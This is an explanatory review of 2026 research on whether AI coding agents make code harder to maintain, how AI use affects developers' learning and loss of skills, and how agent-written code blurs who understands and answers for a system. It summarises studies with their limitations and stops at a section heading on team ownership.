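Eroded code matters to a company that uses agents only if it makes the agents fail or cost more. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it makes them fail. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents make each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier work. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

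Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked on their own earlier code. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points (19.6% against 33.6%). The gap was larger for the third change in a sequence than for the second.

Almost all of this came from code that was already failing. In 68% of cases the agent's starting code did not pass the earlier tests, and agents ended with every test passing in only 1.9% of those. When the starting code did pass, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers', with a difference of 2.7 points in favour of their own code (confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave to other agents is mainly broken behaviour rather than hard-to-read code. The experiment by Borg and colleagues, in which people made the later change, is consistent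 with this, since its participants inherited only working code.

Many of those inherited failures came from unfinished tasks. No system completed more than 53% of the first tasks, and each then had to build on its own code without seeing the tests it had failed. In a company, much of that work would probably have failed code review or automatic tests and been sent back. A team that merges only changes that pass all existing tests should therefore do much better than these agents did, if its tests cover what matters.

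Code that passes its tests may still be harder to change later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed some functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. They then asked an agent to fix a bug or add a feature, starting from either the rewritten code or the original human code. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 points. Standard measures such as complexity generally did not explain the gap. The clearest signs were small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors.

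In the online shop, for instance, one version of a function might reject an address without a postcode, and another might store it with the postcode left blank. If no test covers this case, both versions pass the tests, but a later feature that prints shipping labels works with only one of them.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Patel and colleagues used older models, ran each task once and saw their biggest drop on large professional codebases. In the study by Pan and colleagues, the typical project had fewer than 2,000 lines and the typical change was 17 lines. A small program has fewer places where a hidden difference can cause trouble.

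Untidy code can still raise costs when the agent succeeds. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares clean and messy versions of the same code on 33 tasks. Cleanliness made no difference to whether agents finished, but they used fewer resources on the clean versions. When agents succeeded from both starting points, Pan and colleagues found that they used a median of only about 3% more tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) on their own code. Any saving from clean code is probably modest on a single task, and nobody has yet shown how it adds up over years.

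Stronger models have been released since all of these tests were run. People in METR's pilot, for example, worked much faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, one of the models in SlopCodeBench. The success rates are therefore probably too low for the best agents at the end of 2026. The evidence already supports giving agents single, well-tested changes, and Liu and colleagues' data suggest that agents can also do simple code cleanup. The evidence doesn't yet show that agents can keep a growing system sound for many months with nobody checking the design.

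Maintainability would stop mattering to people only if agents succeeded nearly every time. If agents handle 95 of the shop's next 100 changes, an engineer has to make the other five, which will tend to be the hardest ones, in the parts of the code that have become most tangled. The monthly average would look excellent even though changes like these would take longer than they used to.

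## Gaining and losing technical expertise

Even if agents become very good at routine changes, engineers need enough skill to handle the ones agents get wrong. AI could reduce that skill by slowing down learning, so that an engineer takes longer to master a new technology or never does. It could also weaken skills she already has, because she stops practising them.

To study how AI affects learning, researchers can give people something unfamiliar to work on, let half of them use AI, and test everyone without it an hour later. Studying the loss of existing skills takes longer, because researchers have to test the same people without AI before and after a long period of using it. The evidence on learning is therefore much stronger.

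*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) treats whether someone is "still learning" as depending on both the person and the subject, so an engineer with 20 years' experience is a learner again when she opens a library she has never used. The problem that managers at BNY Mellon worried about in juniors may therefore affect experienced engineers too.

### Errors as practice

Before AI assistants, a developer who hit an unfamiliar error would usually search for the message, read several explanations, try a fix and perhaps watch it fail. She only wanted to fix the program, but she also learned how that part of it worked. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, call this incidental learning. Now she can paste the error into an agent and get a working fix in seconds, without the reading or failed attempts.

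Research on learning gives some reason to worry that engineers who use AI tools will gain less expertise. Fan draws on a distinction between performance, which is how well people do during practice, and learning, which is what they can still do later and in different conditions. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for challenges that make practice feel harder but often lead to more durable learning. A tool that makes practice easier can therefore improve performance while reducing learning.

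*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) models skill as z = L(e, a), where z is the skill a person can show without help, e is the effort she puts into practice, and a is how much she uses AI. Yao assumes that L(0, a) = 0, so no amount of AI use builds skill without effort, and that AI makes real effort more productive. On these assumptions, the same tool can speed up one person's learning and stop another's, depending on their effort. The first assumption is probably too strong, because a developer who skims an agent's fixes is likely to learn something.

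### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. Developers often learn to write such programs on the job.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. The researchers randomly gave half the participants an AI assistant, a chat panel that had access to their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everybody could search the web. Then they all took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, on reading code and on finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out questions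 on writing code because a developer can easily correct syntax mistakes with a search or an AI query.

Not every error is useful practice. In a pilot, only 60% of the people without AI finished both tasks, and several got stuck on Python details unrelated to Trio, such as how to format text. In the main trial, everyone got hints on those details.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap is 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time.

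The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower than the other group, which Shen and Tamkin describe as 17% lower. Since the other group scored 67%, the AI group's score was about 25% lower in relative terms. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points, so the exact size is a little uncertain.

AI did not clearly save time. The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The time limit may have hidden part of the gain, since four people without AI did not finish the second task, while everyone with AI did. Some AI users also spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

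Screen recordings are consistent with the idea that people learn by working through errors. The median was one error in the group with AI and three in the group without it. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had AI. People without AI also encountered many more errors specific to Trio, such as the warning that appears when a developer calls an asynchronous function but forgets to make the program wait for its result. Fixing the mistake requires understanding how waiting works in Trio, which was on the quiz. The gap between the groups' quiz scores was largest on the debugging questions.

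However, Shen and Tamkin randomised access to AI, not the number of errors, so their trial is good evidence that AI reduced learning in this setting but weaker evidence about why. For example, people in the AI group also spent less time actively coding, which could also have reduced their learning. But those who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so time spent typing probably matters less than thinking.

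Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but the paper's table lists more than half as having at least seven years of coding experience, although Shen and Tamkin have since corrected typos in that table. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the label makes little difference to the result.

The trial covered about an hour of work with one library, followed immediately by a quiz, so it cannot show whether the gap would last through a month of using Trio on a real project, where people who delegated the first task would have more chances to learn. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn than an employee would. They also used GPT-4o, now an old model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because developers do even less themselves when using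 them. Anthropic sells an AI coding tool, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Some AI users did better on the quiz than the average person without AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What the participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
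| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
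| Iterative debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. These averages are not enough to conclude that AI does no harm as long as people ask it questions.

The trial cannot show that, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or better programmers, and might have scored well anyway. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost. The groups are also tiny, and 86% is the average of two people's scores. Anthropic states in its summary that the analysis does not establish cause.

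To find out whether the way people use AI matters, researchers have to assign it at random. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues that came close to this, with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the control group on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Students with the same model, set up to give hints instead of solutions, did 127% better on the practice problems and showed no detectable loss on the exam. The design of the tool can therefore change how much people learn, at least when teenagers are learning mathematics.

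Not every trial has found that AI reduces learning. In Contractor and Reyes's trial with 211 students, also in Fan's review, those with access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes a large study in which AI improved performance on the task but made no significant difference to conceptual understanding. The trial with Trio had one of the more negative results, but it's one of the few with professional developers.

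### Students working with a coding agent

Most professionals now work with agents that edit their files. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web version of noughts and crosses, with a five-by-five board and two symbols per player per turn.

Balepur and colleagues randomly gave each student either an AI agent that edited the student's files directly or a chatbot that could not see the student's code. The chatbot offered at most five lines of generic example code, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The study did not include a group without AI because people in such groups tend to use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI did so.

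After up to 50 minutes on the game, students answered 12 questions about the code they had just submitted.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users had built a more complete game in less time, but they averaged about 67% across the four types of question, against 84% for chatbot users. When agent users had to pick their own code out of two snippets, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups scored about the same only on the questions about changes.

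Questions about code that students have just produced partly test whether they typed it themselves, because people naturally recognise what they have typed. The next part of the experiment came closer to testing independent ability. Students had 20 minutes to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way of winning, with only the chatbot to help. Students who had used the agent earlier did four percentage points better, but the confidence interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

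Balepur and colleagues attribute the tie to two effects that cancel out. In their statistical model, agent users gained about 18 points because they started from a more complete game and lost about 20 because they understood it less. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise how well students understood their code, and the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

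Before building the game, each student took a short quiz on web programming. Among students who used the chatbot, those who did well on the quiz built better games. Nearly everyone who used the agent built a good game, so the quality of the game didn't distinguish strong students from weak ones. In both groups, stronger students understood their code better. A manager who judges junior engineers by what they produce with an agent might therefore see little difference between one who knows the field and one who doesn't.

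Careful review seemed to help the agent users. The seven who approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through by typing another prompt averaged 62%. These students also chose how to work, and the careful reviewers had scored higher on the earlier quiz. Even so, the careful reviewers did worse than the average chatbot user.

The experiment involved students, one small project and an older model, GPT-4.1. It also tested their understanding of particular code, which Balepur and colleagues distinguish from general skill. There is less evidence on professionals who use agents. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, had 24 developers get started on an existing codebase with either Copilot's chat assistant or its agent. The agent cut the average time by 61.7%, and developers moved from working on the problem to passively supervising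 the tool. Appelt and Glauben raise the risk of skill erosion, but this is an inference because they measured time, workload and behaviour rather than skill.

### Eight years of competitive programming

An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show how skill develops over a career. Yao used records from 2018 to 2025 to follow 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and enter contests. Each user has a rating, as in chess, based on contest results against other users.

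Yao linked some of these users to the rosters of two competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students. Contestants cannot use AI in the finals of either competition, which are supervised and held in person, and they generally qualify through rounds that also restrict outside help. Anyone can practise with AI on Codeforces.

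The records do not show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who submits an AI's answers should succeed more often on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into one score for AI-style practice.

Among the 5,283 active users who were not on the rosters, those with higher scores for AI-style practice improved more slowly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. Among the 1,407 roster members, the relationship was weak and could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

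In the ICPC, the relationship was reversed. Among contestants who had entered their first rated Codeforces contest after GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021, those who moved further towards AI-style practice tended to be on teams that solved more problems. Each standard deviation of this shift was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8. This part of the analysis is based on 67 people.

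Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to replace practice and others use it to support practice, but practice records don't distinguish between them. Qualifying rounds without AI eliminate most of the people who replaced practice, so among those who qualify, greater AI use is associated with greater skill. The open website includes both groups, and those who skipped practice lower the average.

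The study has several weaknesses, most of which Yao acknowledges:

- The score may not measure AI use. Users who joined between 2019 and mid-2021, before either Copilot or ChatGPT, practised in much the same way as later entrants did at the same stage of their careers. The change was also largest on harder problems, where AI was weakest.
- Codeforces cannot enforce its rule against AI in contests, which dates from September 2024, so ratings may partly reflect how well people use AI.
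- Many users stopped practising and dropped out of the analysis. With a looser definition of an active user, AI-style practice went with slower progress among roster members too.
- Roster members often have coaches and teammates, which could weaken the link between how they practise alone and how fast they improve.

The study is therefore only suggestive, and the effects are small, but it is some evidence that AI does not affect everyone who practises with it in the same way.

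Chess is a more encouraging precedent. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But a player training against a computer still has to think about every move, whereas a coding agent can do the work in the engineer's place.

### Losing skills already held

None of these studies shows anyone getting worse at something they could already do. Yao uses "erosion" to mean skill that fails to form, which appears as slower growth.

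The evidence on whether working engineers lose expertise is indirect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, and data on 36,000 GitHub users, to see how people worked without it. After the ban, less experienced developers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced developers were slightly slower on routine tasks. The less experienced developers had probably been relying on ChatGPT too much, but they could clearly still work without it. The ban came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, so developers had little time to lose skills.

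Engineers' own accounts are often positive. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI and taking on work that had been beyond them. Such reports have some value, since students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues who rated their understanding of their code higher tended to score higher on the questions. But people who can complete a new kind of task with AI may not be able to do it alone, and they may not notice that they have lost a skill until they need it.

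Yao also cites studies of other occupations, with mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a call centre with an AI assistant and found that during outages, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it. They seem to have learned from the tool. Autor and colleagues ran a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, then gave them a task to do without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that accountants at one firm lost expertise in tasks they were still accountable for because they relied on automated software.

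The best-known evidence of lost expertise comes from medicine. Clinics in Poland introduced AI that spots growths during a colonoscopy. Afterward, in examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that Yao cites. Doctors may have become less attentive once they were used to the software. But the rate could have fallen for other reasons, because the periods compared were short and nobody was assigned at random. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and doctors may have been busier in the second. The doctors were also experienced, so the study does not show what happens to trainees. It is a good reason to look for the same effect among engineers, but it does not prove that engineers are affected.

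METR's two trials cannot settle the question for engineers, because the returning developers did different tasks each time. AI outages are also less useful as evidence in software than in call centres, because an engineer can often postpone a difficult task until the service returns, while a customer on a chat line cannot wait.

### What usage records leave out

AI companies hold records of millions of conversations. Fan argues that these records show people using the skills they have, but not whether they are gaining new ones.

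Fan defines learning as K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do without AI at the start and K₁ is what they can do without it after a period of using it. A usage record contains the request, the way the person worked with the AI, and the output, but neither K₀ nor K₁.

| | Usage records | Learning experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Mostly skilled workers | Mostly students and novices |
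| Scale | Millions of conversations | Tens of people to about 1,000 |
| Output with AI | Yes | Yes |
| Skill without AI | No | Yes |
| Years of ordinary use | Partly | No |

Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations, classifies about 57% of use as augmentation, in which the person works with the AI, and 43% as automation, in which the person delegates the task. These categories don't measure learning. An expert who asks for help with a familiar job may learn nothing, although this counts as augmentation. A novice who delegates a task may study the result afterwards, outside the conversation.

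Code records don't measure expertise either. In the trial with Trio, the two people who generated code and then asked about it averaged 86% on the quiz, while the four who simply delegated averaged 39%. Both groups handed in similar work, so a company that counted commits or finished tasks would have seen almost no difference between them.

Some websites, such as Codeforces with its contest ratings, record both practice and skill because they have built-in tests. General-purpose assistants and coding agents have no such tests. Fan tried to make up for this with public data on 181 university students whose conversations with an assistant could be linked to their grades. The students scored much higher on assignments with AI than in supervised exams without it, but assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of AI.

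Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI. Some of the tests should come weeks later and use new problems, because a person can remember an answer for an hour without having learned much. The effects are likely to be smaller in ordinary use than in experiments, perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the study would need thousands of people. Fan says we cannot tell from present data whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

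### Keeping practice in the work

Anthropic and OpenAI offer settings meant to help people learn, such as the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT's Study Mode. As of mid-2026, Fan had found no published test of whether any such mode improves what people can do without AI. This is surprising, since companies could compare learning modes with ordinary ones fairly cheaply. The nearest evidence is the mathematics trial, in which a chatbot that gave hints did not cause the loss that the ordinary chatbot did.

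Mehra and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, have built a prototype called SHIELD that tries to teach developers without interrupting them. It runs beside Claude Code in a code editor and follows the agent's changes and its stated reasons for them. In one example, a developer asks the agent to fix a payment system that keeps resending failed messages at fixed intervals. The agent makes the system wait longer after each failure, with some randomness so that messages do not all go out at once. SHIELD then works through several steps:

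1. It checks a map of what the developer already knows and decides whether the idea is likely to be new to her.
2. If so, it puts a question about the change in a queue, which she can answer whenever she likes.
3. If her answer shows a gap, it writes a short lesson about that change.
4. It tests her again after the lesson and updates the map.

Developers soon ignore a tool that constantly interrupts them, and the design addresses this problem. But Mehra and colleagues have not yet tested whether SHIELD teaches anybody anything. They report promising feedback from demonstrations within their own company, which is weak evidence. The optional queue may also be SHIELD's main weakness, since a developer with a deadline can leave it unanswered for months.

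Other researchers have tried stricter methods, such as making learners attempt a problem before they see the AI's code, or explain the code before they can accept it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents could detect when a user has copied and pasted a task description and encourage the user to rewrite it in technical terms first. This is still a proposal, and the students in their study who wrote technical prompts chose to do so.

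Making people work harder does not always help them learn. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received direct advice on their work, prompts to reflect on it, or a mixture of the two. Students who received direct advice had about three times the odds of revising their work compared with those who received only prompts, and students who received the mixture did best. A tool that answers a beginner's every question with another question may leave them stuck.

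AI can also act as a coach. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, also in Fan's review, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect. An engineer could similarly write the code herself and have the AI criticise it. Coding is a different skill, though, and she would lose much of the time AI could have saved her.

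An engineer needs no special tool to ask about concepts before asking for code, look for the cause of a bug before handing it over, or do some tasks entirely by hand, as researchers have proposed for pilots and doctors who rely on automation. In the trial with Trio, the people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything and scored 26 points higher. Today's agents finish such small tasks much faster, so learning by hand is now slower by comparison, and someone has to provide the extra time. These habits fit the evidence on practice, but the experiments described here did not randomly assign engineers to them.

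Engineers may not want tools that make them practise. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who used the chatbot rated it 2.7 out of 5 as a choice for future tasks and rated the agent 3.9. The option to switch between the two scored highest, at 4.1. One student who recognised the chatbot's value for learning still asked, "What's the point of learning all this", when the AI could do the building. Another experiment would be needed to find out whether people would choose the chatbot when they need the practice.

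## Ownership: understanding the code and answering for it

Ownership concerns the particular system an engineer is working on, which she may not understand even if she has kept all her skills. A developer at BNY Mellon said ownership matters in practice because the person who wrote most of a piece of software knows where to look when it fails.

That reason assumes that the person who wrote the code also understands it and answers for it. This was usually true when developers typed their own programs, but when an agent writes the code, one person may understand it while another answers for it, and sometimes nobody understands it.

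### Counting who wrote the code

Authorship is the easiest of the three to measure, because the version history records who made each change. Researchers calculate each developer's share of the changes to a component. The developer with the largest share is the main owner, and anyone with less than 5% is a minor contributor.

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) applied such measures to Windows Vista and Windows 7. Components with many minor contributors, or without a clear main owner, tended to have more faults before release and more failures after it. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) found the same kind of correlation for files and directories in four other sets of Microsoft code. But *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* found only a weak relationship in seven projects, with a significant correlation in fewer than half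 of them at best.

None of this shows that a strong owner prevents faults. A difficult component may attract many contributors because it keeps breaking. Still, the count was a reasonable stand-in for knowledge, because until recently a developer could hardly make most of the changes to a component without learning how it worked.

### One component and several owners

Suppose an agent has written most of the online shop's delivery component. Ana ran the agent and merged its work, but read only a third of the code. Ben made one small correction, got curious and worked out how the whole component behaves. Carla leads the team, and the company's records list her as the owner. Dan wrote an early version and has since left. The component's version history contains 40 changes.

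| Person | Changes in the version history | Could repair the component alone | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 34 (85%) | No | Feels partly responsible |
| Ben | 1 (2.5%) | Yes | None |
| Carla | 0 | No | Official owner |
| Dan | 5 (12.5%) | Only the early version | None |

Ana is a strong owner by this count, and Ben is a minor contributor, which is a small warning sign according to the Windows research. Yet if the component fails at night, the team should call Ben. The count also depends on how the team configures the agent. If the agent commits under its own name, Ana's 34 changes disappear from her record and Dan, who no longer works there, becomes the main human author, even though nobody's knowledge has changed.

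*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports cases of this from a university course in Latin America. Working in pairs, 36 students had a week to build an application with coding agents. They had to reach 100,000 lines of code and name in each commit the agent that produced it. One team's ten commits all carried only the name of the agent, Codex, so the history did not show which student had directed the work. In another team, a script generated 136,991 of the project's 137,733 lines, and the application used none of the generated lines. Measured by line count, whoever ran the script owned 99.5% of the project, although the working code was in the other 742 lines.

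Of the 36 students, 33 answered a survey about the code they had handed in:

- 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs;
- 52% felt responsible for its defects;
- 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of it to a colleague;
- 55% could not modify it without the agent.

Six of the 17 students who felt responsible for defects were among those who could not modify the code alone.

Pinto and colleagues then compared the answers with the version histories. Neither an agent's share of the commits nor a student's own share correlated with how much the student knew about the code. The partner with more commits felt more ownership in 10 of the 14 pairs that the researchers could compare, but did not report knowing the code significantly better. Students who had read more of the generated code reported more ownership (correlation 0.43) and more knowledge (0.35).

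These are students' opinions of their own knowledge, and the sample is small. The size target also pushed them to generate far more than they could read, so professionals would probably do better. But companies that reward merged code create a milder version of the same pressure.

### Testing what people know about their own code

*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested developers' knowledge directly. The study had usable data from 69 people: 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did two coding tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, with up to 75 minutes for each. One task was to write a new program and the other to change an existing one. The professionals, for example, wrote a program to manage a list of gift ideas and added features to the game Snake. For the AI task, participants had Copilot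 and could use any other assistant.

Two researchers checked which required features worked and scored each result for completeness out of 100. The median score was 84 with AI and 35 without.

The researchers then had to test how well each participant understood a program that nobody else had written. Interviewing everyone would have taken too long, so they used another AI model, OpenAI's o1, to write the questions. After each task, a script sent the participant's code to o1 with instructions to act as a lecturer checking whether a student understood her own work. If the task was to change an existing program, the questions covered only the changes.

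For most tasks, o1 wrote six questions that participants could answer with a line number, such as where the code calculated the length of a game, and three open questions, such as why the participant had chosen a particular way of comparing dates. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code but not use AI or the web. The researchers discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions, including those that a simple keyword search would answer. They marked the answers right or wrong without knowing who had used AI.

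The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. An average of 7.6 valid questions remained for each task, so the gap between the medians is about one question. The statistical model of Martin-Lopez and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, estimates a smaller gap. AI use lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 11), or less than half a question per task.

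The AI users had built more, so they might have faced harder questions. To check this, two of the researchers rated the difficulty of 100 questions from 1 to 3, without knowing which condition each came from. The questions for AI users were about as hard as the others, averaging 1.34 against 1.30 from one rater and 1.50 against 1.48 from the second. An answer could still be harder to find in a longer program, but the length of a participant's code made no clear difference to the results.

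The test may also have been too easy. At least half of the results without AI were perfect, so the test could not distinguish good from excellent understanding and would miss part of any loss.

The loss also varied widely between tasks. Bachelor's students scored 82% with AI and 85% without. Master's students who wrote a set of tests from scratch, the task on which AI helped most, averaged 55% with AI and 93% without, though only 12 people did this task. Among the 22 researchers and professionals, the estimated loss was similar to the overall one, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance.

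Martin-Lopez and colleagues call their measure a short-term proxy for ownership. It tests what people know minutes after finishing, with the code in front of them, but not what they will know in six months or whether they would accept a call at night to fix the program. The researchers also point out that if agents take over debugging, engineers may need a broader understanding of the system, which questions about particular lines don't test.

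The experiment is good evidence of a small loss of understanding with 2025-style assistants. The loss may be larger with an agent that edits files directly, since students in a study by Balepur and colleagues understood their code less well after using such an agent than after using a chatbot.

### Feeling that the code is one's own

People's sense of ownership falls much more sharply than their test scores when they use AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used AI considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% for students who had worked without it.

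In *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), each participant worked with AI at three levels of autonomy, from minimal help to writing the complete code. The more the AI did, the less participants felt that the code was theirs. Their sense of responsibility also fell, though it did not vanish, and they were equally willing at every level to be accountable for software in live use. Weisz and colleagues found a similar sense of duty at IBM, where 89% of respondents felt responsible for keeping copyrighted material out of their code. Of the same respondents, 96% thought the assistant was responsible, although a company cannot discipline an assistant or recover damages from it.

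Working engineers describe a loss of attachment as well. Russo (2026), in *Out of Place in My Own Work*, interviewed 21 software engineers and uses the term "AI-induced displacement" for the ways AI unsettles their sense of craft, identity and belonging. Russo identifies six dimensions:

- how engineers justify and adopt solutions that AI produced;
- changes in their professional identity;
- conflicts with ethical and professional standards;
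- disruption of concentration;
- changes in recognition and collaboration within teams;
- loss of meaning in the work, and doubts about whether the career can last.

Twenty-one interviews can show the range of these experiences, but not how common they are. In *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, Srinivasa Desikan (2026) argues that an engineer's position matters a great deal. Senior engineers can choose which problems to give their agents, while a junior engineer at a large San Francisco company described himself as "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing on his manager's instructions.

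People can also feel ownership of code without much basis. A student in the course that Pinto and colleagues studied wrote, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer", though that student's team had generated 57,000 lines of filler that its game never used. A company that surveys its engineers about ownership will learn something about morale, and perhaps about who is likely to leave, but it should not treat the answers as evidence that the engineers understand the code.

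### Cognitive debt

A team can work safely even if no member understands the whole system, as long as somebody understands each part and the others know whom to ask. Software engineers now call the loss of this shared understanding "cognitive debt".

In a 2025 study of essay writing, Kosmyna and colleagues used the term "cognitive debt" to describe the effect of AI on individuals, some of whom struggled to quote their own essays minutes after writing them. Margaret-Anne Storey, one of the creators of SPACE, applied the term to software teams in a February 2026 blog post. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines it as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system over time.

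Storey's main example is a student team building a product on an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unrelated features, and the students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. Storey draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that programmers build a theory of the system in their heads. Developers have to form at least part of this theory when they write code by hand, but they can skip that step when they accept an agent's code, even if the code is excellent.

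The example is plausible, but it is one team of beginners, and messy code could have caused the same breakages. Storey lists several warning signs of cognitive debt, and most of them have other possible causes:

| Warning sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| Developers avoid changing part of the system | The code has too few tests |
| Changes have effects that nobody expected | Parts of the code depend on one another in hidden ways |
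| New colleagues take a long time to become useful | The business itself is complicated |
| People lose track of who knows what | The team has grown quickly |
| Only one or two people understand the system | The team is small, or experienced people have left |

In principle, a team's loss of understanding can be much larger than any individual's. Suppose a team has 100 components and four engineers, each of whom understands a random half of them. The chance that nobody understands a given component is 0.5⁴, so there are about six components that nobody understands. If AI use reduces each engineer's share from 50% to 40%, the chance rises to 0.6⁴, and the number of components that nobody understands doubles to about 13. Testing the engineers individually would show a loss of only ten percentage points. Real teams divide up their knowledge more sensibly, so they have fewer gaps, but only while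 they know which parts each person covers.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. Some suggest tracking how long repairs take or how often a team undoes changes it had not understood. Others suggest a quarterly audit, in which a team picks the AI-written files that change most often and checks whether two engineers can explain each one. The audit is the more direct measure of understanding, since, as one practitioner wrote of the usual indicators, "None of these metrics measure human understanding directly."

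Tavantzis and colleagues collected opinions and experiences but did not measure anyone's understanding. Storey co-wrote the review, and more of its 76 sources date from the month after Storey's blog post than from any other month, so they are not all independent discoveries of the same problem.

The review cites experimental support at the level of individuals. In a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues, AI-assisted participants completed their tasks but were less able to explain them or apply what they had learned elsewhere. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) states that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. It proposes to measure the debt through developers' success on tasks, recovery from errors, and ability to modify or explain generated code. These are good measures, but Storey's definition also requires a test of what the team knows collectively.

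### What a team needs an owner for

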